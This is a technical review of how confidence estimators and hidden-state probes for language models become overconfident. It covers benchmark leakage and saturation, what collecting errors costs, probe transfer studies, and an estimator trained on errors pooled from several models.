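Suppose a model can solve 80% of new questions, and half of a dataset of 1,000 similar questions leaked into its training data. It recalls the answers to all 500 leaked questions and solves 400 of the other 500. Its accuracy is 90%, and the dataset yields 100 errors instead of the 200 expected if all the questions were unseen. An estimator that learns only this success rate will report 0.90 on new questions, but the correct value is 0.80.

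The leak can also make a useless estimator look good. Imagine one that detects only whether the model has seen a question before, and gives higher confidence if it has. All 100 errors are on unseen questions, so the estimator ranks them below the 500 recalled answers and ties them with the 400 solved ones. Its AUROC is

$$\frac{500 \times 1 + 400 \times 0.5}{900} \approx 0.78 .$$

When all the questions are unseen, the same estimator has an AUROC of 0.5. Holding out part of the dataset for testing won't reveal this, because the held-out part contains the same mixture of leaked and unseen questions.

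A better test is to compare the model's accuracy on the old questions with its accuracy on similar ones written after its training data was collected. Scale Labs keep a private set of HLE questions for this kind of comparison. Much higher accuracy on the old questions suggests that they have leaked, but the builder must first check that the new ones are equally difficult. The builder also has to repeat the comparison for each new model, since developers may add a published dataset to later training data.

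Models with web access can find leaked answers while they work. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on the testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the testers blocked known sources that discuss the exam and used another model to search the transcripts for retrieved answers. They marked confirmed cases as incorrect. This is reasonable for a benchmark score, but in an estimator's training data it would label right answers as wrong, so a builder should discard such cases instead.

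### How quickly question sets run out

As models improve, they make fewer errors even on a clean dataset. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks to find out how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows, which they approximate with the best score so far.

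Their index compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$. For a benchmark with $n$ questions,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2} .$$

Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{n}$ instead of the $n$ in the usual standard error formula, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, if the top model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%, $S$ is about 0.70, where they begin to call saturation high. If the fifth model scores 88% instead, $S$ falls to 0.04.

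A high index doesn't necessarily mean that errors are scarce. Scores of 42% and 40% on 10,000 questions give an index of 0.92, although each model makes thousands of errors. But a benchmark on which the best model scores 99% and the fifth 80% has an index near 0, even though it has few errors for a builder whose target is the best model. A builder can use the index to decide which datasets to be suspicious of, but still needs to count the target model's errors.

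Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, with a share of 54.5% among those more than 60 months old and 42.9% among those released in the past 24 months. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions were among the most consistent predictors in a regression that included other properties. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because a larger $n$ in the formula lowers the index for the same pair of scores.

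Hiding the test questions made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so the comparison is weak. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, had lasted for years. Akhtar and colleagues caution that the groups also differed in age, so it is hard to attribute the difference to expert writing alone. For a builder, the findings are weak evidence in favour of paying for difficult questions rather than relying on secrecy.

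Even expert-written questions can quickly become easier for models. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to HLE, which has 2,500 questions in its final version. When it came out in 2025, the leading models scored under 10%, so each produced more than 2,250 marked errors. Hager and colleagues report that the best accuracy passed 60% within a year.

Whether a model has passed 60% depends on whether it may use tools. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, as of June 2026. The best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 54.8%. At 59.0%, about 1,025 answers are marked wrong, which is large by the standards of the first table. However, the physics and chemistry audits suggest that many of these were marked wrong by mistake.

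The exam's makers have begun to replace it. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, which swaps some easy questions for harder ones and includes a year of corrections. Scale Labs describes it as a successor to use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which faulty questions prevent further progress.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) switched in October to HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, leaving 320 answers marked wrong. It scored 78% on the reasoning half and 58% on the knowledge half, so about 210 of the errors were on knowledge questions. The firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original HLE as a legacy evaluation, along with GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

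Even newer sets can include many questions that leading models already answer reliably. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and at launch seven leading models solved 30 of them on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis kept the other 40. GPT-6 Astra already gets 72% of those right, so running it once on all 40 gives someone building an estimator about 11 errors.

### What one error costs

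When existing datasets run out, the builder can pay for new questions. Hager and colleagues put the cost of GPQA, the larger collection from which GPQA Diamond comes, at about $120,000 for 398 questions. That is about $300 per question. The price of an error is this figure divided by the model's error rate:

| Target model's accuracy | Cost per error | Cost of 500 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | about $500 | about $250,000 |
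| 93% | about $4,300 | about $2.2 million |
| 99% | about $30,000 | about $15 million |

Claude Fable 5's result on GPQA Diamond, with a second model answering the questions it refused, is close to the middle row. At that accuracy, a builder gets less than an eighth as many errors for the same money as from a model that is right 40% of the time. If half the answers marked wrong are not genuine errors, the cost per genuine error doubles again.

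The $120,000 estimate is for one project and assumes that new questions would be as hard for the model as the old ones. As a rough comparison, HLE's $500,000 prize fund comes to $200 for each of its 2,500 final questions, or about $490 per answer marked wrong at 59.0% accuracy, not counting the reviewers' work. HLE costs less per error mainly because its questions are harder. Buying harder questions is usually better value than buying more questions, provided the answer keys are right.

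### Deciding whether a dataset is good enough

Hayes and colleagues preferred benchmarks on which strong models get 20% to 80% of questions right, so that the training data would contain plenty of both right and wrong answers. The variance of a right/wrong label supports this preference. At accuracy $a$ the variance is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 20% or 80%, and 0.01 at 99%. But it falls smoothly and is still 0.13 at 85%, so 80% is only a convenient cutoff. Hayes and colleagues justify the range by class balance, not by an experimental result.

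The accuracy band also doesn't account for dataset size. A set of 20,000 questions at 95% accuracy falls outside the band but contains 1,000 errors, while 300 questions at 50% accuracy contain only 150. Someone building the training set can discard surplus right answers and then adjust the estimator's predicted odds to account for the removal, but discarding answers can't add errors.

A more direct rule is to look for a few hundred genuine errors on distinct questions that the target model is unlikely to have seen. If fewer than about 30 errors remain after checking the answer keys, the grading and the refusals, the builder should treat the dataset as saturated, however large it is. If the count falls between these two levels, the builder has to train a probe and test it on errors kept out of training. An AUROC near 0.75 is uncertain by roughly ±0.15 with ten errors in the test set, and by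 roughly ±0.05 with 100.

These thresholds are rules of thumb, based on sampling error and the number of weights in a probe. They also don't account for the kinds of errors in the dataset. On one HLE question that GPT-5.6-Sol kept failing, the model correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. Training on several hundred errors like this might help an estimator detect misread questions, but not necessarily gaps in the model's knowledge.

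## Testing the estimator on harder questions and finding the cause of overconfidence

An error count can warn of overconfidence before training, but the builder still has to measure it afterwards. The most direct way is to train the estimator on the easy questions and test it on questions the target model often gets wrong. The hard set needs a reliable answer key, but it can be much smaller than a training set because it is mainly needed to measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy. With 200 questions, a measured accuracy near 25% is uncertain by about ±6 percentage points, while an overconfident probe's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by 50 points or more.

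Hager and colleagues ran this test on three models weak enough to fail many existing questions: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters). Their training set had 1,000 multiple-choice questions, with 500 from SciQ, which covers science, and 500 from CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. They included only questions that the smaller Llama-3.2-3B had answered correctly. Each target model got over 90% of these right, leaving fewer than 100 errors per model. Removing these errors too would have matched a saturated dataset more closely, but it would also have made the ordinary probes too easy to beat.

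The hard questions came from GPQA Diamond and from the science, maths, engineering, computing and health categories of MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is a tougher version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, with more wrong options per question. Each model had two linear probes, one trained on the hidden state just before the answer and the other on the hidden state just after it.

| Test set | Target model (accuracy) | Probe reads | Brier | AUROC | ECE | Brier of a constant |
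|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Llama-8B (24.7%) | Before | 0.719 | 0.550 | 0.728 | 0.716 |
| GPQA | Llama-8B (24.7%) | After | 0.494 | 0.685 | 0.551 | 0.490 |
| GPQA | Gemma-12B (32.3%) | Before | 0.663 | 0.466 | 0.667 | 0.664 |
| GPQA | Gemma-12B (32.3%) | After | 0.598 | 0.486 | 0.610 | 0.591 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 (55.1%) | Before | 0.312 | 0.502 | 0.250 | 0.310 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 (55.1%) | After | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.399 | 0.407 |
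| MMLU-Pro | Llama-8B (36.6%) | Before | 0.552 | 0.558 | 0.565 | 0.551 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-8B (36.6%) | After | 0.423 | 0.741 | 0.455 | 0.439 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-12B (52.6%) | Before | 0.453 | 0.467 | 0.448 | 0.450 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-12B (52.6%) | After | 0.387 | 0.732 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4 (68.0%) | Before | 0.219 | 0.636 | 0.106 | 0.229 |
| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4 (68.0%) | After | 0.265 | 0.683 | 0.261 | 0.286 |

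The last column gives the Brier score of an estimator that reports one fixed confidence, equal to the model's accuracy plus the probe's ECE. No probe beats this constant by more than 0.03, and several do slightly worse. In eleven of the twelve cases, the probe does worse than always reporting 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

The AUROC figures vary more. After-answer probes rank MMLU-Pro answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74. GPQA has only 198 questions, so an AUROC near 0.5 is uncertain by about ±0.09, and four of the six GPQA results are compatible with guessing. The after-answer probe has a lower Brier score than the before-answer probe for Llama and Gemma, but a higher one for Phi-4.

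Testing only on easy questions would not have revealed these problems. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions that the three models answer with 93% to 98% accuracy, the same probes had an ECE of 0.008 to 0.066 and a Brier score of 0.020 to 0.070. Both are low, but giving every question a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have produced Brier scores within 0.006 of the probes' scores.

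### One result worked through

Llama-8B got 49 of the 198 GPQA questions right, and its before-answer probe had an ECE of 0.728. If confidence is too high in every group of answers, the ECE is simply average confidence minus accuracy, so the average confidence was about 0.247 + 0.728 = 0.975. A constant confidence of 0.975 would have a Brier score of

$$0.247 \times 0.025^2 + 0.753 \times 0.975^2 \approx 0.716 .$$

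The probe scored 0.719, almost the same as if it had given every answer its average confidence of 0.975. A constant confidence equal to the true accuracy, 0.247, would have scored 0.186. The squared gap between 0.975 and 0.247 adds 0.530. The remaining 0.003 comes from variation in the probe's confidence between answers, which made the score slightly worse.

Suppose a program withheld every answer with confidence below 0.9. Because the average confidence is 0.975, at most 49 of the 198 answers, about a quarter, can fall below that cut-off. Even if all 49 were wrong, the program would still let through 100 of the model's 149 wrong answers.

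On the same questions, the after-answer probe had an average confidence of about 0.80 and an AUROC of 0.685, so it carried some information about which answers were right. However, its Brier score of 0.494 was no better than the score from giving every answer a confidence of 0.80. Recalibration could therefore help this probe much more than the before-answer probe, which barely ranked right answers above wrong ones.

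### Removing the last errors

To see how much the remaining errors helped, Hager and colleagues trained probes for Llama-8B on one set of data that the model answered with 90% accuracy and another that it answered perfectly. With 1,000 examples, the first set contains about 100 errors and the second contains none.

| Test set | Training accuracy | Brier | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 90% | 0.542 | 0.636 | 0.582 |
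| GPQA | 100% | 0.743 | 0.674 | 0.747 |
| MMLU-Pro | 90% | 0.464 | 0.756 | 0.481 |
| MMLU-Pro | 100% | 0.622 | 0.654 | 0.627 |

Removing the errors raised the ECE by 0.165 on GPQA and 0.146 on MMLU-Pro. An estimator that had learned only the success rate would have raised its confidence from 0.90 to 1, adding 0.10 to the ECE. The change in success rate alone would therefore explain most of the increase. The rest suggests that the probe had learned something else from the errors that lowered its confidence on hard questions.

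The effect on ranking is unclear. Without wrong answers in the training data, AUROC fell by 0.10 on MMLU-Pro and rose by 0.04 on GPQA, though the rise is within sampling error. Even the probe trained only on right answers reached an AUROC of at least 0.65, probably because hard questions resembled its training data a little less than easy ones did.

This is the closest Hager and colleagues come to isolating the effect of missing errors, but it covers only one model and removes the questions along with the errors. The questions that Llama-8B got wrong were presumably among the harder ones in the easy set, so removing them would also have made the training questions easier. Reading position also made as much difference as the errors did. In the main results for Llama-8B on GPQA, the before- and after-answer probes differ by 0.225 in Brier score, compared with 0.201 between 100% and 90% training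 accuracy.

More importantly, the ECE was still 0.582 and 0.481 after the probe had trained on 100 errors. That may be too few errors, or the probe may do badly on GPQA however many errors it learns from, because GPQA differs from SciQ and CommonsenseQA in subject, style and level of expertise as well as in how often the model fails.

### Probes that learn from many errors also fail

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly probes degrade as the training data becomes less like the test questions. Its framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the test set the same and changes the training data in five steps. The mildest setting trains on the dataset the test questions come from. The next uses a mixture of other datasets, some for the same task. The other three use a single dataset for the same task, several datasets for a different task, and a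 single dataset for a different task. The tasks are question answering and summarisation. Each probe gets 1,800 training examples, and the study trained over 2,000 probes.

The score is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, a program discards answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. A random order scores 0, the ideal order scores 1, and a negative score means the estimator tends to assign lower confidence to better answers. The table gives average PRR on three sets of short-answer questions for a small neural network that reads either a middle layer or the last layer.

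| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | Llama-3.1-8B, last layer | Gemma-2-9B, middle layer | Gemma-2-9B, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

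The scores in the first row show that the training data contained enough bad answers to learn from. Even so, performance dropped sharply when the dataset changed, and under most shifts the target model's own token probabilities worked better than any probe. For long answers, the middle-layer probe on Llama fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less. The middle-layer probes did better when trained on several datasets for a different task than on one dataset for the same task, so variety in the training data may matter more than similarity of task.

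Some of the decline depends on how the study graded answers. It mainly used AlignScore, an automatic score for factual consistency. When a language model judged the test answers instead, the middle-layer probe's performance on Llama fell less, from 0.68 to 0.45 in the most distant setting.

Stacey and colleagues also found that design choices with little effect on familiar questions can have a large effect on unfamiliar ones. In a smaller comparison averaged over both models, probes on the middle layer scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.25 after training on a different task, while probes on the last layer scored 0.52 and −0.05. Pooling, the way a probe combines hidden states from several tokens, had a similar effect. Averaging over all the answer tokens scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.27 on average under shift, compared with 0.57 and 0.20 for using only the last answer token, and 0.46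 and 0.16 for using the last token before the answer.

Hager and colleagues' probes read the final hidden state at a single token, so a different layer or pooling method might have made them more robust. But a better design probably wouldn't fully solve the problem, because even the best probes in ProbeDrift lost much of their performance. Training on two or four times as many examples gave similar results.

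### What a change of format or topic does

A multiple-choice question and an open question can test the same fact but produce quite different hidden states. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the question format from that of changing the dataset. They grouped seven datasets into short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, then tested probes on other datasets in the same group and on datasets in the other groups. For the model Qwen3-8B, a linear probe on the last hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.79 within the group but only 0.60 across groups. A probe on attention patterns fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

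One input performed almost as well across groups as within a group, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.76 respectively. It combines the entropy of the model's next-token predictions with two numbers describing how much the hidden states vary between layers. But its advantage is less reliable than it appears from these averages. Single-number measures of variation between layers sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders, depending on which dataset had supplied the training data. The ranking of the best inputs also changed considerably on Gemma-3-12B.

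A change of topic can similarly worsen an estimator's performance, even when the format stays the same. Srey and colleagues split short biographies written by Qwen3-8B into single factual claims and trained a probe on 256 graded claims. Only 33% of the biographical claims were correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.78 on other claims from the same set but averaged 0.62 on eight further sets, covering topics such as films, cities and inventions. The model was right more often in all eight sets than in the training set, so harder material can't explain the decline. Different grading may explain part of it, because the judge had reference texts for the original biographies but not for the other sets.

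The same study gives a reason to expect some miscalibration even without shift. Probes on the last hidden state, trained on about 800 examples per dataset, had an average ECE of 0.22 on held-out questions from the same dataset. Each probe had many weights for so few examples, and training stopped when AUROC was best, rather than when calibration was best. Srey and colleagues found that discrimination and calibration did not always improve or worsen together under shift.

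Hager and colleagues asked for concise reasoning before each answer, which may also have weakened their after-answer probes. Srey and colleagues found that probes were generally worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when the model was asked for one sentence of reasoning before the answer than when it was asked for the answer alone.

### Losing the ranking and being overconfident

These studies make distribution shift a serious alternative explanation, but mostly for poor ranking rather than overconfidence. PRR and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so a probe's PRR could stay the same while its average confidence rose from 0.5 to 0.99.

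Suppose a probe loses all ability to rank GPQA answers and gives every answer the success rate of its training data as its confidence. For Llama-8B, it would be overconfident by 0.25 if half of its training examples were right answers, and by 0.73 if 97.5% were. On ARC-Easy, where Llama-8B is right 93% of the time, the probe trained on half right answers would be underconfident by 0.43. A probe that cannot rank answers cannot adjust its confidence to harder questions, and a shortage of errors in its training data fixes that confidence near 1. The largest gaps between confidence and accuracy are likely to require both the loss of ranking and the shortage of errors.

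A further result for Llama-8B fits this account. Hager and colleagues applied the after-answer probe, without retraining, to 500 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems that require a worked-out answer rather than a choice between options. The AUROC was 0.767, higher than on GPQA or MMLU-Pro, so the considerable change of format left the probe's ranking of answers largely intact. Its confidence was still far too high, with an ECE of 0.523.

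### Cues in the question and the answer

A probe can transfer poorly because it predicts errors without detecting anything about what the model has learned. For example, wrong answers in one dataset may be longer than right ones, and a probe that uses length will fail on a dataset where they aren't.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) designed training labels that make such cues useless. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word correctly judged the answer. A right answer followed by "True" and a wrong answer followed by "False" both count as positive, and the other two combinations count as negative. With equal numbers of all four, neither the length of an answer nor the added word predicts the label. The probe has to combine the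 added word with some sign of whether the answer is correct.

They compared these probes with ordinary ones that predict whether an answer is right from its last token. Both kinds were small neural networks trained only on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, with balanced classes and hundreds of thousands of examples. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA and on two unfamiliar datasets, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA asks about obscure people and things.

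| Target model | Training labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Right/wrong | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Four classes | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Right/wrong | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Four classes | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Right/wrong | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Four classes | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

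The ordinary probe for Gemma lost nearly all its ability to rank answers on PopQA, although half of its training examples were errors. This is strong evidence that training a probe on many errors does not guarantee that it will transfer. The four-class probes did better in five of the six unfamiliar tests, but the labels may not be the reason, because the two kinds of probe also read different tokens. All three models tested are small.

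The new labels can't make up for missing errors either. If every answer is right, the correct verdict is always "True", so the probe can classify every training example correctly from the added word alone.

Studies disagree about how complex a probe should be. Bhandari and colleagues found that small neural networks beat linear probes in five of six unfamiliar tests, but Srey and colleagues found that more complex probes generally transferred worse. The amount of training data may explain the difference. The first study trained on at least 643,000 examples per model and the second on about 800 per dataset, too few to keep a larger network from fitting quirks of the data.

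Probes may also respond to how difficult a question looks. A question about the winner of an acting award in 1968 looks harder than one about the capital of France, and a classifier can learn this from the text alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests for this by comparing each probe with classifiers given only features of the prompt, such as its words, its length, any year it mentions, and labels for its subject and expected difficulty. On the study's own 784 questions, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states predicted correct answers only 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers. On obscure questions from before the model's knowledge cutoff, it did 2.5 points worse.

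Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states added 25 points on PopQA and 21 on TriviaQA, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. Llama's probes also kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when they were moved between datasets without retraining. The probes for Qwen and Gemma did worse than that guess on average. A larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 6 points on PopQA, so size doesn't explain the difference. The study suggests that the reason is Llama's training, which included a stage that taught the model to decline questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. If so, results for one model family may not hold for another.

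Text cues also predict errors in longer reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on the mathematical reasoning of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked or reversed its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Adding the probe's score to these features improved the prediction, so the hidden states added some information, but the text features alone predicted errors almost as well as the probe.

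Their probe was also well calibrated overall, but it was often overconfident on wrong solutions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave a confidence of at least 0.5 to 81% of the wrong solutions in which one step had made the right answer unreachable, and to 47% of those that another attempt could still have corrected. These failures had little effect on overall calibration because wrong solutions were a minority of the data. A test on hard questions should therefore report confidence on wrong answers separately.

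### Separating the causes

To find out how much overconfidence comes from having too few errors in the training data, a builder has to vary the number of errors while keeping the subject, the format and, as far as possible, the questions the same. The target model must still make plenty of errors, so for a very strong model the builder would have to substitute a weaker related model.

For an after-answer probe, every training set can use the same questions. The builder samples each question many times and keeps those that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Bhandari and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question and got both right and wrong answers for many questions. The builder then takes 1,000 of these questions and makes several training sets with one answer to each, of which 0, 10, 30, 100 or 500 are wrong. The layer, token, regularisation and length of training stay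 the same.

This doesn't work for a before-answer probe, because the hidden state is the same whichever answer the model then gives. The builder has to use different questions with matched success rates instead. For example, if the model gets each of two questions right half the time, one can supply a right answer and the other a wrong one.

The builder then tests every probe on new questions from the same subject and format, and on equally difficult questions from another subject or in another format. The figures below are invented and show average confidence minus accuracy.

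| Test questions | 10 errors in training | 500 errors in training |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject and format | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| New subject, equally hard | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With these figures, the shortage of errors would account for most of the overconfidence on the familiar subject. The new subject would add 0.05 to the overconfidence when errors were scarce and 0.15 when they were plentiful. Confidence falls from the left column to the right even if the probe learns only the new success rate, so the builder should also compare the AUROCs. If the gap shrinks but the AUROC stays at 0.5, the extra errors have lowered the average confidence without helping the probe recognise wrong answers.

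None of the studies of probe transfer described here varies both factors in this way. Hager and colleagues changed the number of errors, but only between two levels, and the questions changed too. Stacey and colleagues varied the shift and fixed the number of training examples, but they didn't fix the share of bad answers, and they acknowledge that their five settings mix changes in topic, answer length and difficulty. Srey and colleagues varied the number of graded examples and the dataset, but they didn't set the share of errors independently. Their results therefore don't show how much of the 0.728 gap for Llama-8B came from missing errors and how much from unfamiliar questions.

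A builder with about 200 graded hard questions can run a cheaper check by training a new probe on some of them and testing it on the rest, rotating the groups so that every question is used for testing. Stacey and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that linear probes could still work well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The hidden states contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed. If the new probe ranks hard answers well and the old one doesn't, the problem is the easy training data. If the old probe also ranks them well, recalibration may be enough. If neither does, the builder should try another layer or token before paying to collect more errors. With so few examples, though, a failure is only weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

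## Collecting real errors from a strong model

Developers whose datasets contain too few errors can collect more from hard benchmarks, questions about images and odd variations of easy tasks, where strong models still fail. The mistakes of weaker models may serve as substitutes. These sources differ in cost and in how closely their errors resemble those users will encounter.

### How many graded answers it takes

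Work on older models suggests that the number of graded answers needed is modest. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned judges on up to about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets. About 1,000 were enough to beat simpler estimators, and the gains shrank after about 5,000.

Those figures count all answers, correct and incorrect. The target models, versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral with 7 to 13 billion parameters, made many mistakes. A strong model would have to answer far more questions to make as many.

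Two further experiments by Kapoor and colleagues bear on whether one model's errors can substitute for another's. In the first, they replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong one but kept the original labels, so a judge could learn only which kinds of question the model tended to get wrong. This judge still did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, though clearly worse than a judge trained on them. An estimator can therefore get much of its score from learning which topics a particular model tends to get wrong, and a stronger model may fail on different topics. In the second experiment, a judge built on Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than a judge built on LLaMA-2 7B. A judge can apparently assess another model's answers without much difficulty, at least when the two models have similar ability.

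### An estimator built from borrowed errors

Pinocchio, which Hayes and colleagues published in September 2026, is the most thorough attempt to collect enough errors from current models. It is a separate small model that reads the answer itself instead of the target model's hidden states. Its prompt contains the names of the benchmark and the target model, the question, any image, and the first 800 characters of the answer, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether the answer is correct. The confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images, with LoRA for two to three hours on four GPUs. Scoring an answer takes about a tenth of a second.

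The training data consists of 32,419 graded answers to questions from 20 benchmarks. To collect errors, Hayes and colleagues favoured benchmarks of middling difficulty, included 11 benchmarks with images, which supplied 17,778 of the answers, and pooled answers from seven models. Four of the models were strong (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3) and three were less capable (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B). They put all answers to the same question in either the training set or the test set, so that Pinocchio could not score well by memorising questions.

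The table compares it with other estimators that need only one answer, on 1,953 test answers. The last row is for a constant estimate equal to the overall accuracy.

| Estimator | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |
| Stated confidence and answer length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence, as given | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
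| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Always 0.523 | 0.5 | 0.249 | 0 |

Pinocchio ranks answers far better than the others but is less well calibrated than rescaled stated confidence, partly because Hayes and colleagues fitted the rescaling on half of the test answers and gave Pinocchio no such adjustment. The low ECE of the rescaled scores is also of little use, since their Brier score barely beats the constant. Still, Pinocchio's ECE of 0.107 is large for benchmarks it trained on. On four open models it had not trained on, its ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30, although about 100 graded answers were enough to correct most of this miscalibration.

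The comparison appears to leave out the strong models, because its breakdown by target lists only GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. Pinocchio ranked the four strong models' answers almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.856, and its ECE was 0.131. But the only baseline Hayes and colleagues report for these models is answer length, which had an AUROC of 0.595.

### What the name of the benchmark gives away

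In the test set, accuracy ranged from 17% on HLE to 88% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Based on the published counts, an estimator that looked up the benchmark's name and reported the accuracy on that benchmark would have an AUROC of about 0.75, higher than any competing method in the table. Those methods did not receive the benchmark's name, so the gap between 0.863 and 0.649 overstates how much Pinocchio learned about individual answers.

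Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.813 without the names of the benchmark and the target model. Removing only the target model's name lowered it to 0.850, so the benchmark's name mattered more. Users' questions don't come with a benchmark name, so 0.813 is the fairer figure for real use. It may still be too high, because a question's style can reveal where it came from. Within single benchmarks, where the lookup would score 0.5, Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.793.

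A stricter test used 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. Among answers to the same question, the average AUROC was 0.726. Hayes and colleagues argue that an estimator had to use the answers to achieve this, but it could also have used the model's name, since some models are right more often than others. They therefore swapped answers between models but kept the names where they were, and the AUROC was still 0.705. Pinocchio evidently uses the answers, though it may also identify the model from their style.

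The estimator's mistakes suggest that it relies on each benchmark's success rate. On HLE and its image version, where few answers were correct, it assigned confidence below 0.2 to 50–63% of the correct answers. On three benchmarks where over 70% of answers were correct, including GPQA, it assigned confidence above 0.8 to 17–22% of the wrong answers. The same problem is worse on saturated data.

The AUROC was 0.909 on benchmarks of medium difficulty, 0.840 on hard ones and 0.724 on easy ones. Hayes and colleagues link the low figure on easy benchmarks to a scarcity of errors, but the average accuracy on those benchmarks was only 74.6%, and they contributed 199 errors to the test set. The result is therefore weak evidence about datasets with 97% accuracy, although it shows that Pinocchio already performed poorly at a much lower accuracy. Difficulty may not be the cause of the low AUROC. HallusionBench,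 a test of visual illusions, had a higher accuracy than CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts (84.7% against 67.8%), and also a higher AUROC (0.861 against 0.651). In a separate analysis, Hayes and colleagues found almost no correlation between a benchmark's accuracy and its AUROC.

Pinocchio handles new benchmarks better than new domains. When training left out five benchmarks at a time, the average AUROC was 0.875 on those and 0.877 on the rest. But the training data often still included closely related benchmarks, such as the image version of HLE when HLE was left out. When training left out a whole domain, the AUROC fell further than it did for new target models, and the ECE rose to 0.271.

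### Mistakes made by weaker models

A weaker model is the easiest source of errors, because the questions and answer keys already exist and running a small model on them takes little compute. Hayes and colleagues tested whether such errors help by training Pinocchio first on data from the four strong models and then adding data from the others. The counts in the table come from the final training set.

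| Sources of training answers | Answers | Mean AUROC on eleven unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| Four strong models | 19,505 | 0.649 |
| The same and GPT-5-mini | 24,089 | 0.778 |
| The same, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 | 32,419 | 0.814 |

The larger amount of data can't explain much of this gain. In another test, Pinocchio reached 96% of its full performance with only 5,000 examples, so increasing the number from 19,505 to 24,089 should have made little difference. The new answers must have contained something missing from the strong models' answers.

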